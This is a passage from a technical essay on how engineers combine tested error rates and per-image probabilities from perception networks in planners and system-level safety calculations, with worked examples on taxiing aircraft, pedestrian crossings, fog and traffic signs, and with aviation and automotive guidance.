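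In every task except Intersection, the planner that used images did better than one without them until nearly every image was noisy. It did worse in Intersection because the classifier often misread noisy images of traffic lights with high confidence. No threshold on uncertainty can catch such errors, and the belief update gives them full weight. Temperature scaling did not help either; the fitted temperature of 0.961 made this classifier slightly more confident. The planner had also made its plan using the same proportion of noisy images that it later received, so these tests were easier than encountering fog unprepared would be.

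### The taxiway as a Markov chain

A planner uses a perception output to decide what to do now, while a safety calculation estimates, before release, how often a system that makes such decisions will fail. Păsăreanu and colleagues did such a calculation for a plane that TaxiNet guides along a taxiway. They replaced the camera and the network in the calculation with the table of errors measured in testing.

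The model has five positions (on the centre line, slightly or far to either side) and three headings (straight, left and right). Each step has three parts:

1. The model draws a reported position and a reported heading at random, using the table rows for the true position and heading.
2. The controller chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right, based only on these reports.
3. The equations of motion, reduced to a short list of rules, give the plane's new position and heading.

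The result is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The plane fails if it moves more than 8 m from the centre line, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns by more than 35°.

A reader can follow the chain by hand using the published probabilities. A plane on the centre line that points straight should continue straight, but the network's errors make the controller turn right 26.6% of the time and left 12.1% of the time. A mistaken right turn leaves the plane slightly right of the line, pointing right. The controller should then turn the plane back, but 19.9% of the time the controller goes straight, and the plane ends up far to the right. From there, the controller goes straight again 17.2% of the time, and the plane leaves the taxiway. This sequence has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.91%.

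The matching route on the left has a probability of only 0.006%, because the network recognises 96% of left headings but 52% of right ones. The plane needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, and only these two routes take three, so its total risk over three moves is still 0.91%. The same calculation gives a 1.7% chance that the plane turns too far. For longer journeys, the researchers used PRISM, a program that adds up the probabilities of all such routes. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

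Engineers can use a per-image probability in the same calculation by sorting the scores into ranges and treating each range as a separate report. If a car brakes when the detector's score is at least 50%, the earlier set of 1,000 images gives a miss rate of 30/100 and a false-alarm rate of 30/900. But if the car acts on a belief built up over many images, the chain's states must also include that belief, which can greatly increase the number of states. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this because their controller responds only to the latest reports.

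### A check before each decision

The researchers repeated the analysis with the run-time check described earlier, which rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. On the 82.1% of test images that pass, heading accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, and position accuracy from 62.4% to 65.8%.

These seemingly modest gains cut the total risk over three moves by more than half, from 0.91% to 0.39%. With the new table, the three mistakes that take the plane off the right side have probabilities of 23.7%, 14.9% and 11.1%. Small improvements multiply when an accident requires several mistakes in a row. Even small errors in the table multiply in the same way, so a test set that makes the model look slightly too accurate would make the calculated risk much too low.

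When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of aborting was very small. If each image has a 17.9% chance of failing independently, the probability of ten consecutive failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But ten images taken from the same spot in the same light are nearly identical. If darkness makes the first one fail, the others will probably fail too, and the system could abort far more often than the model predicts. The model also keeps the plane in the same place while the system takes new images, although a real plane might still be rolling.

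### Confidence intervals for the whole system

The 0.91% is calculated from estimated probabilities, so it also has sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to convert the counts in the table into a confidence interval for the plane's risk. FACT first derives a formula for the risk in terms of all the unknown probabilities, then searches for the highest and lowest plausible values of the risk. It could not analyze more than four steps within two hours. Their code counts the starting position as the first step, so four steps cover only the three moves worked out above.

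Leaving out errors that never occurred in the test cut the time for one shorter calculation from 141 seconds to 6 and barely changed the interval. The same comparison was not possible for longer journeys, where a rare error has more chances to occur.

Another approach is to give every transition in the chain a range of probabilities and calculate the risk under the worst values in those ranges. This is easier to compute but can be more pessimistic, because the worst case may combine values that could not all be true at once. Cleaveland and colleagues used this approach for a car that brakes when its detector reports an obstacle. They also widened each range to cover the change in detection probability within a distance band.

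In their synthetic test, the detection probability was 62% at 30 m, 50% at 35 m and 38% at 40 m. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 500 of 1,000 test images taken between 30 and 40 m. The usual 95% interval is 47% to 53%, which excludes the true values at both ends of the band. Widening it on each side by the full difference between those values, about 24 percentage points, gives 22% to 78%, which is safe but imprecise. A band from 34 to 36 m needs only 5 extra points on each side, but with 200 images its interval is already 43% to 57%, so the final range is 38% to 62%. Narrower bands therefore help only while each still contains enough images. In the test, the widened ranges gave safety estimates that included the true figure for every band width, while the unwidened ranges did so only for very narrow bands.

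Peper and colleagues extend the interval method to places where the network was never tested. They calculate a lower bound on the probability of a safe journey, and the probability that the new place fits the intervals behind that bound. Suppose the bound is 99%, but the new error rates have only a 9% probability of lying within the old intervals, as in the example of the pedestrian detector in a new city. The 99% bound then has very little support. Engineers can see from this that the old calculation no longer applies, although knowing this doesn't make the system safe in the new place.

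### Stopping for a pedestrian

The same method works for traffic rules. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) considers a car approaching a crossing. The car must stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop if the pavement is empty or holds some other object. It can change its speed by only one unit per step. In the paper's illustrative confusion matrix, the network has a 10/15 chance of recognising a pedestrian at each step, a 2/15 chance of mistaking the pedestrian for another object and a 3/15 chance of reporting nothing.

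A car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. Reports of "pedestrian" and "object" both slow it down, so each of the first nine steps succeeds with probability 12/15. The tenth requires a correct report of "pedestrian". The car stops where it should with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089 (the paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point). A car limited to speed 1 can stop in one step, so only the last report matters and the probability is 10/15, or about 0.67. With the same network, the slow car is more than seven times as likely to stop where it should.

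They also varied the balance between recall, the share of pedestrians that the network recognises, and precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but the accompanying drop in precision made it stop more often when no pedestrian was there. No setting was best for both requirements, so engineers have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

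A year later, Badithela and colleagues replaced the illustrative matrix with test results for YOLOv3, a camera-based detector, on nuScenes street scenes. Within 10 m, it missed 127 of 158 pedestrians, and the car met its requirements only about 20% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to a real car, because the researchers had not trained the detector on nuScenes and their model did not track objects from one image to the next. The results are more useful for showing how the choice of table affects the calculation. At low speeds, using a separate table for each distance roughly doubled the calculated probability of meeting the requirements, compared with using a single table for all distances. Counting only whether the detector had found any pedestrian, rather than counting each one, also raised the probability. The detector and controller were the same throughout, so a calculated safety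 figure is hard to interpret without a description of the table used to produce it.

### Bright and dark taxiways

Lighting makes a similar difference on the taxiway. Watson and colleagues built separate chains for bright and dark conditions from the two sets of TaxiNet images described earlier. Their tables count position and heading jointly, which also removes the assumption that errors in the two are independent.

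They calculated the risk that the plane strays or turns too far during two stretches of 20 steps each. The plane has at least a 90% probability of starting on the centre line and pointing straight, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 10%.

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
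| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by nearly half. Using it assumes that the lighting changes at random at every step, with bright and dark conditions as frequent as they are in the test set. An airport that allowed the system to operate only in daylight could use the 3.0% figure, provided its daylight resembles the daylight in the test images.

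Engineers often don't know in advance how conditions will alternate, so Watson and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches. Suppose the risk of failure during each stretch is at most $\epsilon$ from any starting condition in a certain set, and a plane that has not failed always ends the stretch within that set. Then the risk over $k$ stretches is at most $1 - (1-\epsilon)^k$. With bright stretches only, they could use an $\epsilon$ of 1%, which limits the risk over ten stretches to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, they needed an $\epsilon$ of 30.6%, which raises the bound to 52% after two stretches and 84% after five. They acknowledge that such bounds are not tight, and warn against taking the absolute figures too literally because the model of the plane is so simplified.

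In a second test, the conditions were parts of a race track for a small simulated car with lidar. The worst-case risk was 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns, which suggests that the designers should improve left turns first.

### Mistakes that last for several steps

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their calculation assumes the test images are independent samples of what the camera will record in use, and that the distribution of those images does not change. Using separate tables for bright and dark conditions relaxes the second assumption for one known cause of change, lighting. The chain also assumes that the error at each step does not depend on the error at the previous step. This is the same mistake that produced the odds of 1,024 to 1, but here it affects the calculated risk instead of the belief.

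The independence assumption can make the result too pessimistic. In the crossing example, the fast car needed ten suitable reports in a row. If the network always produced the same output for the same pedestrian, the car would stop correctly 67% of the time instead of 8.9%.

For the plane, the assumption is more likely to understate the risk. Suppose glare makes the network report a left heading in every frame, while it reports the side of the centre line correctly. From the centre line, the controller turns right. The plane is then right of the line and points right, but the network reports a left heading, as if the plane were already returning to the line, so the controller goes straight. It does the same at the next step, and the plane leaves the taxiway after three moves. The chain gives this sequence of reports a probability of only 0.15%, because it treats the three misreadings as independent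 errors. If such glare affected one run in 100, the total risk over three moves would rise from 0.91% to about 1.9%.

Watson and colleagues' method addresses part of this problem by keeping the lighting constant for 20 steps at a time, but it still draws errors independently within each stretch. Engineers could also record whole runs and measure how often the network repeats a mistake in the next frame. They could then add a "misreading in progress" state to the chain, with its own probabilities of starting and ending. Conformal bounds calibrated on whole journeys do not require the assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame.

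## Choosing between per-image probabilities and tested averages, or combining them

The planner and the safety calculation in the previous section can use either per-image probabilities or tested error rates, so engineers still have to decide which to rely on. The two are directly comparable because a tested error rate is also a probability forecast. If 4% of a detector's "road clear" reports were wrong in testing, using this figure in a planner means assigning a 4% chance of an obstacle after every such report.

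On data like the test data, a tested average is a calibrated forecast, apart from sampling error. Its resolution is low because it changes only with the reported label or, if the engineers kept separate tables, with the test condition. A per-image probability can change with every image, so it can separate safe cases from dangerous ones with the same label, but it can also be badly wrong about either.

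### Splitting the Brier score

The split of the Brier score from the first section shows which effect is larger. To derive it, sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability $p_k$. Let $w_k$ be a group's share of all cases and $q_k$ the observed frequency of the event in it. The average score within the group is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes the remaining step, averaging over the groups. The average of $q_k(1-q_k)$ is the base-rate part, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, minus the resolution, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the overall frequency. The other term averages to the miscalibration, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$.

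A constant forecast of the overall frequency scores only the base-rate part of the Brier score. A per-image probability beats it only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful when it meets this condition. To compare per-image probabilities with a table that gives a separate rate for each condition, engineers subtract miscalibration from resolution for both forecasts and choose the one with the larger result. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts.

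### A clear road in fog

Suppose a detector reports "road clear" 1,000 times in a test. It misses an obstacle in 8 of the 800 reports made in clear weather (1%) and 32 of the 200 made in fog (16%), or 40 of 1,000 overall (4%). The table compares three forecasts of the chance that an obstacle is present.

| Forecast | Clear weather | Fog | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
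| Overall average | 4% | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 |
| Accurate in each condition | 1% | 16% | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.0348 |
| Overconfident model | 0.5% | 2% | 0.0036 | 0.0039 | 0.0387 |

The overconfident model separates fog from clear weather, so it has the same resolution as the accurate forecast. But its probability in fog is off by 14 percentage points, which adds 0.2 × 0.14² = 0.0039 to its score, enough to make it worse than the constant's. The negative log-likelihood gives the same ranking, with 0.133 for the accurate forecast, 0.168 for the constant and 0.175 for the overconfident model, but penalises the overconfident model more heavily.

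A difference of 0.0003 is too small to establish with 1,000 reports. If the reports are independent, it is only about one standard error, while the improvement from 0.0384 to 0.0348 is nearly three standard errors. The test therefore gives good evidence for distinguishing the two conditions but very little for preferring the constant to the overconfident model.

Ranking the forecasts by the planner's costs can also give a different order from ranking them by Brier score. Suppose braking costs 1 and always prevents a collision. If a miss costs 10, braking is worthwhile when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1/10. The planner never brakes on a forecast of 4%, so the 40 misses cost 400. With the accurate forecasts, it brakes in fog, which costs 200, and the 8 misses in clear weather cost 80, for a total of 280. The overconfident model's forecasts never exceed 10%, so the total is 400, the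 same as with the 4% forecast. The results can change if a miss has a different cost.

| Cost of a miss | Brake above | Overall average | Accurate in each condition | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 400 | 280 | 400 |
| 40 | 2.5% | 1,000 | 520 | 1,600 |
| 80 | 1.25% | 1,000 | 840 | 840 |

When a miss carries a loss of 40, the overconfident model leads to the highest loss, because the car drives on in fog. When a miss carries a loss of 80, the same model does as well as the accurate forecast, because even its 2% forecast is above the threshold. The Brier score averages the excess loss over all possible thresholds, while a planner usually has one or a few. If a miss carries a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.1% and all three forecasts make the car brake every time. The choice between them could matter only if the detector had some group of reports with a miss rate below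 0.1%.

### What the individual image adds

Engineers can get the accurate forecasts of 1% and 16% without a per-image probability by keeping one table for clear weather and another for fog, provided the car can detect fog. A per-image probability improves on those tables only if it separates cases within each condition.

Suppose the model splits the 200 foggy reports into two equal groups. It gives one group a 4% probability of a miss and the other 28%, and the groups contain 4 and 28 misses. The Brier score falls from 0.0348 to 0.0319. If each miss counts as a loss of 10, the car brakes for only half of the foggy reports, and the total loss falls from 280 to 220. The model loses its Brier score advantage over the weather tables if its miscalibration exceeds 0.0029.

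Engineers can also correct the overconfident model, because it still gives a higher probability of error in fog than in clear weather. A correction that raises 0.5% to 1% and 2% to 16% would make the model as good as the tables. However, the calibration set must contain fog. If it contains only clear weather, engineers would learn to double the odds at 0.5%, and applying the same correction at 2% would give only about 4%.

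### Warnings about the current input

The main argument for per-image probabilities is that a system needs to detect when its input is unusual. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, argues that computer vision applications should use only methods with calibrated epistemic uncertainty. In one illustration, two models learned a noisy sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range, an ordinary network gave wrong values with no sign of a problem, while a deep ensemble's variance grew. A tested average has the same defect as the ordinary network, because it stays the same however unusual the input is.

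Valdenegro-Toro also surveyed 16 applications, including robots that detect fruit and software that reads chest X-rays, and found that most did not estimate uncertainty. One breast-cancer detector combined three networks to improve its accuracy but did not use their disagreement, which could have helped flag doubtful cases for a doctor.

Averages can also hide where the risk is concentrated. In the fog example, 80% of the misses come from 20% of the reports. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* warns that single figures such as accuracy and recall reflect reality only partially and can create a false sense of safety.

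Separate tables answer this objection only for conditions that engineers thought of and tested. An ordinary confidence score may not help with unanticipated hazards either, because the tests under shift showed that per-image probabilities are least reliable on the inputs where a warning would be most valuable. When Valdenegro-Toro converted a photograph of food to greyscale, a standard detector labelled plates as people with confidences of 77% and 81%. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues also favour per-input uncertainty, but they acknowledge in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that temperature scaling calibrates a network only relative to a particular dataset.

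### Evidence that an outsider can check

The main advantage of tested averages is that other people can check them. An assessor who has the frozen software, the labelled images and the definition of an error can repeat the count without knowing how the network works. With a fresh sample, the assessor can also test whether the original result was luck. The binomial bounds described earlier then limit the true error rate. By contrast, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) point out in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* that deep ensembles and Bayesian networks generally come without statistical guarantees.

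But assessors can also test per-image probabilities by freezing the model and drawing a reliability diagram. If the overconfident model gives 200 reports a 2% probability of being a miss, about 4 should be misses. Finding 32 would reveal the overconfidence. This test needs more data than testing an average, because each range of scores needs enough cases of its own. By the rule of three, confirming a stated risk below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent cases in that range without a miss.

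This reply also shows that the two approaches are alike in that both average over a group of images. A calibrated 2% is an average over all the images that received that score, just as the 16% is an average over all the foggy ones. Engineers define the foggy group, which people can understand and act on in advance, for instance by keeping the car off the road in fog. The network defines the group of images that score 2%. People cannot plan around that group, but the software can respond to the score at once, even when nobody has identified the cause.

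The stronger objection to a network's own probabilities is that one fault can affect both its answer and its confidence. If a dirty lens hides a pedestrian, the network may have no internal sign that anything is missing. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) adds that the inputs needed for an accurate answer can differ from those needed to estimate uncertainty. For example, a rain sensor may help predict when a network will misread a traffic sign, even though it does not help the network read the sign.

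### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper puts this idea into practice with a separate component that looks up a tested error bound for the current conditions. Kläs and Sembach introduced it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). The wrapper treats the perception network as a black box, so it also works with a network that outputs only point estimates. Engineers build it in four steps:

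1. They choose quality factors that may affect the network's accuracy, such as rain, darkness, distance or a dirty lens, and find a way to measure each one during operation.
2. They run the network on labelled data and train a decision tree to predict from these factors whether its answer is right. The tree repeatedly splits the data at the factor and value that best separate right answers from wrong ones. Its final groups are called leaves.
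3. They run the network on separate data that represent the intended use, count the errors in each leaf, and compute an upper bound on the leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. They add a scope check, which estimates whether the system is being used where it was designed to work. For a traffic-sign reader built for Germany, the check could use the car's GPS position.

In the fog example, the tree might have one leaf for clear weather and one for fog. At 99.9% confidence, 8 misses in 800 reports give an upper bound of about 2.6%, and 32 in 200 give about 25%. Using these bounds instead of the observed 1% and 16% deliberately miscalibrates the estimates on the cautious side. The Brier score rises from 0.0348 to about 0.037, which is still lower (better) than the score from using the overall average.

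The scope check can raise these figures. If there is a 5% chance that the car is outside its intended scope, and engineers count every answer there as wrong, the 2.6% figure for clear weather rises to 1 − 0.974 × 0.95 = 7.5%.

A tree makes it easy to see why an image received its error rate, but the rate can jump at the edge of a leaf, so moving a pedestrian from 14.9 m to 15.1 m may change the estimate considerably. Gerber and colleagues tested smoother alternatives on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The ordinary tree scored 0.1218, while always using the average error rate scored 0.2028. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored slightly better than the single tree at 0.1191, and the other alternatives scored between 0.136 and 0.163.

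The study rejects the forest for many uses because its miscalibration was 0.1126, compared with 0.0007 for the single tree. That difference may come largely from how the researchers grouped the forecasts. A forest can output a different value for almost every case. If each case then forms its own group, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so resolution reaches its maximum and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration. Two of the smoother methods show almost exactly this pattern. Grouping does not affect the total Brier scores, and the forest's is slightly better than the tree's.

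The tree improved greatly on the average, but it used the exact distance to each pedestrian, which the simulator supplied. A car whose detector has missed a pedestrian would not have that distance.

### A test on traffic signs

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested a wrapper that uses several images of the same traffic sign. They started with 1,307 image series recorded as a car approached German signs, and used 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They added realistic combinations of rain, darkness, haze, glare, dirt and blur to the images, based on historical weather data. The calibration and test series were ten images long.

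The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over the images so far lowered the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The new wrapper estimates the uncertainty of the vote. Besides the current image quality, its decision tree uses the number of images so far, the number of different predictions, the share of earlier predictions that agree with the vote, and the summed certainty of the agreeing predictions.

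The table compares it with simpler ways to estimate the vote's uncertainty. The resolution figures are calculated from the published parts of the score.

| Uncertainty used for the vote | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.0526 |
| Current image only | 0.0039 | 0.0011 | 0.0498 |
| Product of all images' uncertainties | 0.0092 | 0.0057 | 0.0490 |
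| Highest of the uncertainties | 0.0038 | 0.0100 | 0.0588 |
| Lowest of the uncertainties | 0.0060 | 0.0015 | 0.0481 |
| New wrapper | 0.0180 | 0.0010 | 0.0356 |

The new wrapper's Brier score is about a third lower than the constant forecast's, mainly because its resolution is higher. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) calls this proportional reduction the Brier skill score. For comparison, the accurate forecasts in the fog example have a skill score of 9%. Taking the highest uncertainty is so cautious that it scores worse than the constant forecast. Multiplying the uncertainties assumes that the images' errors are independent, and nearly all of the resulting miscalibration is overconfidence.

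For 65.9% of the cases, the new wrapper gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence. If that bound holds, the error rate in the remaining third must be at least 15%, since the overall rate is 5.57%. A planner can therefore use the wrapper to separate the signs it can act on from those that need another look or a cautious default.

The 99.9% is probably too optimistic, however. Groß and colleagues got about 110,000 calibration images from only 392 series by creating 28 versions of each with different conditions. Errors on versions of the same sign are likely to be related, so a bound that treats the images as independent is too low. The bad weather was also artificial, and the researchers drew the calibration and test conditions from the same source.

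The test also left out the scope check, because all the images were within the intended scope. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applied wrappers to the analysis of blood samples, omitted it for the same reason. These results support looking up error rates in known conditions, but they provide no evidence that a wrapper recognises unknown ones.

### Adding the network's own score

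Engineers can also use the network's probability as one of the factors in the tree. Each leaf then contains a tested error rate for a combination such as "fog, with a high probability". This gives the planner some of the resolution of a per-image probability without assuming that the probability is calibrated.

Each extra split needs more data. In the earlier example, the network's score divided 200 foggy reports into two groups of 100, with 4 and 28 misses. For the safer group, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is 14%, which is above the braking threshold of 10%, so the car would still brake for every foggy report. With 40 misses in 1,000 reports, the bound would fall to about 6%, and the car could drive on. Kläs's 2018 overview warns that images with particular quality problems may be rare in a representative sample and hard to collect.

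Another option is to use whichever is higher, the leaf's error bound or the network's corrected probability. If the network estimates a 2% risk in fog, the planner uses the leaf's 25%. If the network estimates 40% in clear weather, the planner uses the 40%. This protects against overconfidence while still letting the network flag risks that the conditions alone would not indicate. However, the combined number is no longer calibrated, and the poor result from taking the highest uncertainty across images shows how much harm excessive caution can do. Engineers should therefore test the combined rule itself.

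Scaled conformal margins and TaxiNet's run-time check, both described earlier, also use signals from the networks to decide how to apply test results.

### Guidance for aircraft and cars

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both kinds of evidence in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. For the safety assessment before approval, developers should use test performance to estimate conservatively how often each type of failure will occur. They should also allow for the gap between errors on development data and errors on new data. For example, if the measured error rate is 3% and the bound on the gap is 1 percentage point, the assessment should use 4%.

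The guidance adds that such errors are "quantities on average". It suggests developers look for the parts of the operating range where errors concentrate, then change the design or restrict use there. In the fog example, this would mean reporting the 16% separately or excluding fog from the approved conditions.

During operation, the system should be able to indicate a level of confidence in its output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". It should also monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. An uncertainty wrapper appears to fit this wording as well as a probabilistic network does. The objective on confidence sets no numerical standard for calibration, so developers must choose and justify one.

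EASA acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs further study. Its guidance initially excludes machine-learning components from the highest levels of criticality. EASA also asks developers to record data in service to check whether the original assumptions about the inputs still hold.

These guidelines are preparatory, and the binding rules are still in progress. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on EASA's first proposed AI regulations had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a third issue of the guidance, which extends it to more advanced automation.

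For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is faulty but the intended design cannot handle a situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Henne and colleagues relate per-input uncertainty to ISO/PAS 21448, an earlier edition of the first standard, and argue that calibrated confidence, together with detection of unfamiliar inputs, can reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios. A tested average cannot do this on its own, but it is more direct evidence of how often the system fails in known scenarios.

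### A decision procedure

Engineers can make the choice in this order:

1. Work out the probability at which the system should change its action. If braking costs 1 and a miss costs 10, it is 10%.
2. Build tables of tested error rates, with upper bounds, for conditions that the system can recognise in use. If every bound is on the same side of the threshold, the tables already give one action for all conditions, and a per-image probability is useful only if it can identify exceptions within them.
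3. If the rates within a condition seem to vary, correct the network's probabilities on a calibration set and compare them with the tables on new data. Use both the Brier score and the planner's actual costs, and include images from conditions that the calibration set did not cover.
4. Use the per-image probability if it wins by more than sampling error. If it wins only in familiar conditions, restrict it to those and use the tested bound elsewhere. If it does not win, keep the tables.
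5. Add a check for inputs outside the tested scope, and decide what the system will do when the check fails, such as slowing down or handing over to a person. Neither a tested bound nor a corrected probability is reliable there.
6. Test the complete system, including the rule that combines the outputs, and use those results in the safety assessment. Repeat the test after any change to the network, the correction or the threshold.
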